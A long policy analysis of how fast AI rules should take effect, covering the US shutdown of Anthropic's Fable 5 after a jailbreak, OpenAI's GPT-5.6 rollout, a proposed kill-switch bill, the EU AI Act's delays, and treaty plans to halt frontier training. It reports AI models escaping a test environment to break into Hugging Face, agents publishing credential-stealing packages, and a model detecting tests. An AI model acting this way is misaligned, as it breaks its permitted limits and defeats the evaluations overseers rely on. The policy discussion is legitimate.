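R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that a cloud service has none. This is true of a ban on foreigners, which nobody could have policed user by user, but Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint for a complete shutdown. The ban was therefore easy to enforce only because it was wider than the government had asked for, and because Anthropic, unlike DeepSeek, had not released its models' weights.

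### The negotiations that followed

The government ordered the halt without saying what would end it, so its main work began after the models were off. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes intense daily talks over the following two weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, examined Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them.

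Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users still faced a minor inconvenience after the order ended. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

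It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four parts:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could learn of it

If a scale like this had existed beforehand, Commerce and Anthropic could have argued about a score instead of whether there was a problem at all. The Garante had published its conditions for ChatGPT's return within two weeks. Lutnick's letters referred to progress, safeguards and future "protocols and standards", but set out no test that another developer could apply to its own model. They also gave Anthropic little assurance. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved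 the right to change both the licence requirement and the list of approved organisations.

These accounts don't include a figure for what the talks and tests cost the government. The work occupied senior people on both sides, including a cabinet secretary and an Anthropic co-founder, and it covered only two models. An agency could not easily repeat that for every important release.

### Who paid, and how much

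Legion, which makes software for lawyers, had put Fable 5 at the centre of its product development within days of the launch. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. In its lawsuit, described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), the company called the harm from losing access immediate, irreparable and existential. As a litigant, Legion had reason to make the harm sound as large as possible. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so most customers could return to a model they had been using a week earlier.

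Switching back still took work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find and redirect every internal tool that might call on the two models, record when access ended, and work out which foreign employees could have reached the models indirectly. Companies with no foreign staff had also lost the service.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's newest models. Three days into the ban, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The US government had made a similar mistake in Iraq, though here it could restore access by sending another letter.

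Allied governments had no part in the dispute, but the shutdown weakened their cyber defences, according to Axios. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. By late July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. If foreign governments conclude that they need their own AI suppliers, that would be the order's most lasting harm and the hardest to trace back to it.

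None of these losses comes with a measured figure. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus listed the order as an example of government action that could damage its reputation and business, but the report mentions no sum already lost. The closest available figures are forecasts from FutureSearch, which modelled Anthropic's finances during the ban and again after it ended. Its pessimistic valuation rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion after the ban ended, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its forecast date for the share sale moved from December to November 2026, and Anthropic did go public that November. In this model, the order mostly made a bad outcome worse without changing the likely one, but these are one forecaster's estimates of what investors would think.

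### Security reasons and contested facts

Lutnick's letter gave no explanation for the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. On this account, the government used its legal powers as a last resort after persuasion failed. Semafor reports a further worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

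Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor faults. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same faults. All eight models it tried, including its own cheapest model and the Chinese-developed Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single example of how to exploit one. If that is right, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published the evidence others would need to assess the risk themselves.

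Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic complained that an unexplained letter on a Friday evening met none of these conditions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a power in an essay earlier in June, and proposed a fuller law in November.

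There was also some reason to doubt that the government was treating Anthropic like any other company. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. When the June order came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right. But Anthropic had itself described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and some observers thought this gave it little basis to object when officials believed it.

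### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers' first doubt about the order is whether letting a foreigner use Fable 5 counts as an export. The user types a question and receives an answer, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as receiving it. Mayer Brown adds that the department issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

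The government could answer that access to Fable eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a finished program, but the rules on foreigners inside the United States still don't treat giving them the finished program as an export.

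A second difficulty is that the order was broader than the rule Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence services in a list of countries that includes Russia and China. The order applied equally to, for example, a nurse in Canada. Lutnick also cited a power to place temporary controls on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter with 12 questions for Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that this power requires.

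Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the order. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export law has always covered intangible technology and is meant for exactly this kind of model, one with both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal authority plausible, partly because a model's answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but not for a worldwide ban.

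Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued to challenge it. As in Italy, an emergency measure achieved its immediate aim before a court could rule on whether it was lawful.

The R Street Institute warns that rules that look arbitrary encourage evasion. Nobody evaded the June order, because it only needed one company to comply, and that company could not hide. The order's weak legitimacy instead caused problems with allies, in Congress and among the more than 120 cybersecurity and technology specialists who signed a letter asking the government to lift it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

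Much of this criticism has little to do with speed. Lutnick could have stated his reasons, cited a rule that fitted the order and set conditions for lifting it, all in a letter that took effect the same evening. Fair warning and a proper hearing would have taken longer, and how much time the government could safely allow depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### GPT-5.6, held back before its launch

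Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, again because of concerns about hacking. OpenAI had shown officials the model before launch, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of customers, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at around 20 organisations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the customers' names and the government gave its views on them. CAISI ran more tests, and on 9 July OpenAI released the model to everyone.

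| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Form | Order, with civil and criminal penalties | Request |
| First users allowed | None | About 20 organisations |
| Wait for general access | About 19 days from the shutdown | 13 days from the preview |

Real events are unlikely to offer a much closer comparison of abrupt and gradual intervention than these two cases, which involved the same government, the same month and a similar danger. The gradual intervention went better. Nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6, so delaying it took away nothing people were already using. The older GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and the developer did not have to apply a nationality test.

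But the request to OpenAI differed from the order to Anthropic in more than speed. Officials had seen GPT-5.6 in advance, and no published jailbreak had forced them to act. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a competitor that turned down a request, which made the higher levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid credible. OpenAI probably cooperated partly because of the sudden order to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

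Going gradually did not make the process more lawful or more open either. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules, and other critics objected that it had no published criteria and no appeal. The White House denied that it was licensing anything, and an official told Axios that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). If so, a disappointed customer had no government decision to challenge in court. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

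### A bill with steps between nothing and a shutdown

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California and one of the four who had questioned Lutnick, concluded that the government needed better tools. In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), he complained that it had improvised with a trade law and had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Two days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

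The bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could then order a slowdown or, if lesser measures would not be enough, a shutdown. Politico lists possible triggers, including a system that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

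Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Defying one for 18 days would therefore cost up to $360 million, less than 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's valuation at the time of the June order, and a developer of that size might be able to afford it. The fines would matter less than the company's need to stay on good terms with the government and its customers, which was also the main pressure on it in June.

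The bill may not have covered either of the incidents that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outside users. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Fable 5 jailbreak had harmed nobody, so it does not clearly fit the triggers that Politico lists. The bill also has a revenue test. Broadband Breakfast describes it as requiring the model to have earned $500 million in the previous year, which Fable 5 could not have done because it was three days old. Politico describes it as covering revenue from such technology in general, and a large developer would pass that easily.

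A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill relies more on regular outside audits, which could give officials evidence before an emergency.

In late November 2026, Lieu's bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. He wanted a vote before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If that fails, he will be better placed to try again, because his party takes control of the House in January and has elected him to its fourth-highest post there.

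## The EU AI Act's staged start

The European Union's AI Act gave companies between six months and three years' notice, while the letter that shut down Fable 5 gave Anthropic none. The Act came into force in August 2024 and was due to apply in full by August 2027, which makes it the best available test of gradual rules for AI. More than two years after the Act came into force, most of its rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply because the EU has postponed them.

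### A timetable arranged by subject

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

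The Act presumes that a model belongs in this top group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This compute threshold is 100 times the 10²³ threshold that the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses to identify general-purpose models, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

The table compares the original timetable in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) with the dates in force as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the changes.

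| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labelling of chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
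| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

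Most parts of the AI Act each take full effect on a single date, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which lowered the same limit repeatedly. The Act therefore works more like several sudden rules with long notice, and Acemoglu and Jackson's argument for gradual rules does not apply to that design.

From August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. In Becker's terms, the expected fine during that year was zero. This was the closest the Act came to a gentle first step. If the Commission had shared Washington's worries about Fable 5 in June 2026, it would have had to wait another seven weeks to use the Act against Anthropic.

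The Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules for them apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer could sell a single unit on 1 December 2027 and go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

This form of grandfathering encourages an anticipation effect because the AI Act's cut-off, unlike the Montreal Protocol's baseline year, is still in the future. By postponing the cut-off, the EU permanently enlarged the group of exempt systems. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every few months, but it gives companies a reason not to improve old systems.

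### How the Omnibus became law

Calls to "stop the clock" on the Act grew during 2025. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that companies, legislators and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, asked for a postponement, while 31 digital rights groups opposed one. That September, a Commission official told the European Parliament that an overall moratorium on the Act was "not on the table".

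Two months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* notes that pressure from business and lobby groups was growing at the time. Negotiators had hoped to agree on a text in April 2026, but a dispute over regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

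The official reason for the delay was that the supporting work was late. Companies normally show that a product meets EU law by following harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications written by European standards bodies. Without them, each company has to interpret for itself the Act's general requirements on matters such as accuracy or data quality. The Commission had also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, as Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) reports.

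Outside bodies must inspect many medical devices before sale. By October 2025 the EU had approved 51 such bodies under its medical device law, but HealthAI, an organisation that studied four member states, points out that these bodies needed extra expertise in AI and data science before they could also assess devices under the AI Act. HealthAI found more widely that guidance and inspectors were due to arrive after the duties they were meant to support.

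The Omnibus did more than change dates. Some of its changes relaxed the law and others tightened it:

- **Training staff.** Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, with no guaranteed level.
- **Machinery.** Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must write similar ones into a separate machinery law by August 2028.
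- **Sexual images.** The new ban covers systems built to make such images, and also systems that can foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards.
- **Labelling.** The Commission had proposed giving older systems six extra months to mark their output. The final law allows four.

The late decision also removed much of the benefit of long notice. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, and companies that gambled on a delay benefited, as critics of transitional relief would have predicted. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear, though the old dates were fixed too.

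### Late authorities and a small office

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. Governments had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, a year after the law came into force. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most had not done so a week before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries.

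In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, only 11 countries had finished naming their authorities. The Greek newspaper report *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia as having named none, and ten other governments as having made only a provisional choice. The Commission can take legal action against governments that miss the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, and a German member of the European Parliament has asked it to do so.

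In 2025 Hungary passed a law allowing the police to use facial recognition at Pride events. Legal experts cited by Biometric Update believe the AI Act prohibits this, but the Hungarian government has failed to name an authority to enforce the prohibition.

European governments had far more notice than the enforcers of Prohibition, but they missed their deadline, and many were still not ready afterward. Notice gives an authority time to prepare, but it doesn't make a reluctant government use that time.

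The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has made more progress, though with a small staff. The original plan was to employ more than 140 people, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* reported in May 2024. The office had just over 125 in September 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed its hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities.

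By July 2026 it had 145 staff, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Only about half work in the two units closest to enforcement (34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

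Whether 72 people are enough depends on what they have to do. Checking that a company has published a document is quick, but testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities requires specialists, who are scarce. Pour Demain, a policy organisation cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. There are few leading developers, so the office could concentrate on them, as campaigners have urged.

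### A voluntary code and the first formal questions

Companies can show that they meet the Act's rules for general-purpose AI by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. According to Soares, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but signatories can expect "increased trust" from the Commission, which plans to check mainly whether they follow the code.

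The code is the base of a structure much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions. The levels above it are formal requests for information, tests of the model, orders to fix a problem and, at the top, removal from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million.

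The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks.

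The large number of missing summaries suggests that a year of duties without fines did not get many companies to comply. Some may still have been within the law, because the deadline for models released before August 2025 is August 2027.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. The Commission had announced no fines against developers of general-purpose models. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to go on to testing models, removing models from the market and imposing fines. Four months is too short to call this a failure, since the pyramid is supposed to begin with questions.

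OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal login details. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that unclear law may partly explain the omission. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by deaths, physical damage, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission reads it as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind the courts.

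It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Act applies more clearly to GPT-5.6, which also took part and went on sale during the incident. This uncertainty comes from the Act's wording, so it would have existed even if every part of the Act had applied from the first day.

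### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. It expected the maker of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. Together, these costs come to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. Businesses using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the system needed it.

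These figures leave out the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a company needs to keep its products compliant. The study behind the Commission's estimate put the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. A small company with one product would therefore pay far more per product than a large one that already has such procedures.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated a total cost of €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to use a high-risk system, which would be 40 per cent of its profit at a 10 per cent margin. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk and that many companies already did part of the required work.

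All these estimates predate the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared, and none compares a fast start with a slow one. The Omnibus describes the burden as heavier than expected but does not quantify it. Its argument about speed is still reasonable. Suppose a company spends €100,000 on complying before the standards exist, and there is an even chance that the standards will force it to redo 40 per cent of the work. Waiting for the standards would save the company €20,000 on average (0.5 × €40,000).

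### Did the delay correct the rules or weaken them?

Supporters of the delay can argue that the transition worked as it should. Before companies had to rely on its standards and inspectors, the EU discovered that both were late and changed the dates. It also used the time to add a rule. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. Eleven months later, a ban on systems that make such images without consent was in force. Indonesia and Malaysia had reacted much faster by temporarily banning Grok.

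However, the EU learned less from the transition than this account implies. Dewatripont and Roland's argument depends on an informative first stage, which the high-risk rules have not had because they have never applied to anyone. Officials have learned that their own preparations were slow, but not whether the rules prevent unfair hiring decisions or cost too much.

Critics see the delays as partly self-inflicted. The rights groups' letter, published by epicenter.works, describes a "vicious cycle of delays", in which hesitation in Brussels encourages hesitation in national capitals. The missing authorities then became one of the official reasons for postponing the rules, so a government that disliked the Act could help to delay it by doing nothing. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that fears about competitiveness had also slowed implementation.

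Lobbying does not explain everything, though. The rules for general-purpose models bind some of the world's richest companies, yet the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule despite the Trump administration's hostility to EU digital rules. Late technical standards are a convincing reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. The duty to train staff needed no such standard, so weakening it looks more like a concession to businesses that found it burdensome.

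The next year should provide better evidence about why the EU delayed the high-risk rules. If the standards and authorities are ready by late 2027 and the rules begin on time, lack of preparation will look like the main cause of the first delay, but if the EU postpones the rules again when everything is ready, political pressure will be the more likely explanation. Spain is a useful comparison because it set up Europe's first AI supervisory agency and an early programme for testing systems under supervision. If Spanish companies wanted a delay just as much as companies in countries with no authority, the lack of an authority was probably not the companies' main concern.

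Measuring how much the delay harmed the public will be harder. Existing privacy and discrimination laws still cover hiring and credit software, so only harm that the AI Act would have prevented can be attributed to the delay. Comparing complaints from before and after December 2027 could help measure that harm, but six countries have yet to name the authorities that would collect them.

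## Proposals for a worldwide halt to frontier AI

The EU's AI Act lets companies keep training more powerful models as long as they follow its rules. Some researchers want governments to stop that training altogether, usually through an agreement between the United States and China that would last for years.

Companies are unlikely to stop on their own for long. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Nobody had to enforce the pause, because OpenAI chose it and could end it at will. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it could detect a test about half the time.

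Each week of delay gives competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. The biologists of 1974 hardly felt this pressure. Rodriguez adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A halt that bound every company would remove this excuse, but someone would have to enforce it.

### The MIRI draft agreement

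The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty in 15 articles. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and try to get nearly every other country to join.

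The draft sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model belongs in its top group. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the ban's starting level. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ calculations.

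To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to place every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, so together they would reach 10²² in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

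Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't track would have to stop making them. In the data centres they would use cameras and power readings, and repeat some of the declared computations, to check that nobody was training a banned model. If these methods weren't good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after just over four years, a training run small enough to need no permission could match one that the treaty bans today (3^4.2 ≈ 100).

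The penalties fall on governments and escalate from diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions, but with armed force at the top. A government that attacked would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would end the attack.

The agreement has no end date, and the halt might last for decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters in that time.

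### What would be cheap to police, and what would be intrusive

Chip production is the easiest part to watch. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of those chips. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. China is developing its own suppliers, so production may become harder to watch.

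The largest data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is therefore far below the size that inspectors could be confident of finding.

The limit has to be that low because the training ban is so strict. A hidden group of 10,000 H100s could do 10¹⁹ calculations a second and finish a banned run in about 28 hours (10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 100,000 seconds). A looser ban, aimed only at models beyond the present frontier, would let inspectors ignore small clusters. The difficulty of enforcement here depends on how strict the ban is, and introducing it more slowly would not make it easier to enforce.

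The research ban would be much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft also forbids teaching or publishing banned research, which would invite a free-speech challenge in the United States. Research has no single supplier that governments could control, as advanced chipmaking does in ASML. A few people with ordinary computers might discover a better method, and a project that small would be hard to detect, according to the draft's own commentary.

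Another weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. Such an inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council, which at first would consist of those two countries. If one did veto an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

Scher and colleagues considered registering chips in phases. Sites with more than 100,000 chips would have 10 days, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30, and smaller sites would follow. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give governments longer to hide chips. Bitcoin miners in China showed that owners can easily move hardware when they have a reason to.

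### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but lack some of the operations that efficient training needs. Some of these chips could have the weights of one approved model built permanently into their circuits.

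Governments would still have to find and monitor the training chips that already exist. Fithian thinks most would turn up in the records of manufacturers, sellers and tax offices, because a business that hides $10 million of computers can't claim the tax savings on them. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones became available. Enforcement would then shift from data centres worldwide to a small number of factories, whereas the MIRI draft would require inspectors in data centres for as long as the agreement lasted.

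The hardwired pause is also easier to enforce because it applies to larger training runs. Fithian says Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months to train. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the training would have taken at least 10²⁷ calculations, or 1,000 times the MIRI limit. A developer cheating with a tenth as many chips would need ten times as long, or more than three years, to match Astra.

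This plan combines an abrupt stop to production with a gradual retirement of existing machines, much as the final CFC bans did. Unlike Americans with old air conditioners, most AI customers would have a good substitute, because they only want to run models. Only people who wanted to train new models would have much reason to smuggle the old chips. But advance notice of the production stop would encourage companies to stockpile training chips, so governments would have good reason to impose the stop suddenly.

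Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint published in English, set out several of the plan's weaknesses:

- The pause may fail if governments don't find enough of the existing training chips.
- Cheating will become easier to hide as training methods improve.
- The developers of approved models could become monopolists, because no new competitor could train a rival model.

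The plan would allow some training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work openly. It assumes that the United States and China both want a pause and only need proof that the other is keeping to it. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part to obtain.

### Removing the hardware

Writing in Townhall soon after the order against Fable 5, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, welcomed the order and proposed that the world "get rid of the compute" behind frontier AI. He called this "too simple to fail". In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he again argued that a halt must target the chips.

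His Townhall article doesn't explain how governments would find and destroy the hardware or prove to one another that they had. Once the hardware was gone, though, they would have much less to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to develop superintelligence. They don't propose this because the world would lose the AI services it already uses. *The Closing Window* (2026) also treats switching off all AI chips as a last resort, for cases where governments don't trust the monitoring.

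A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is milder. It would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Companies could presumably keep training new models with the chips they already have.

| | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause | Removing the hardware |
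|---|---|---|---|
| What governments must police | Chip factories, all but the smallest chip clusters, and researchers | Chip factories, and existing training chips until they are retired | Chip factories and hidden chips |
| What people can still use | Existing models and small new ones | Approved models | Little or no frontier AI |
| Length | No end date, perhaps decades | About 10 years | No end date given |

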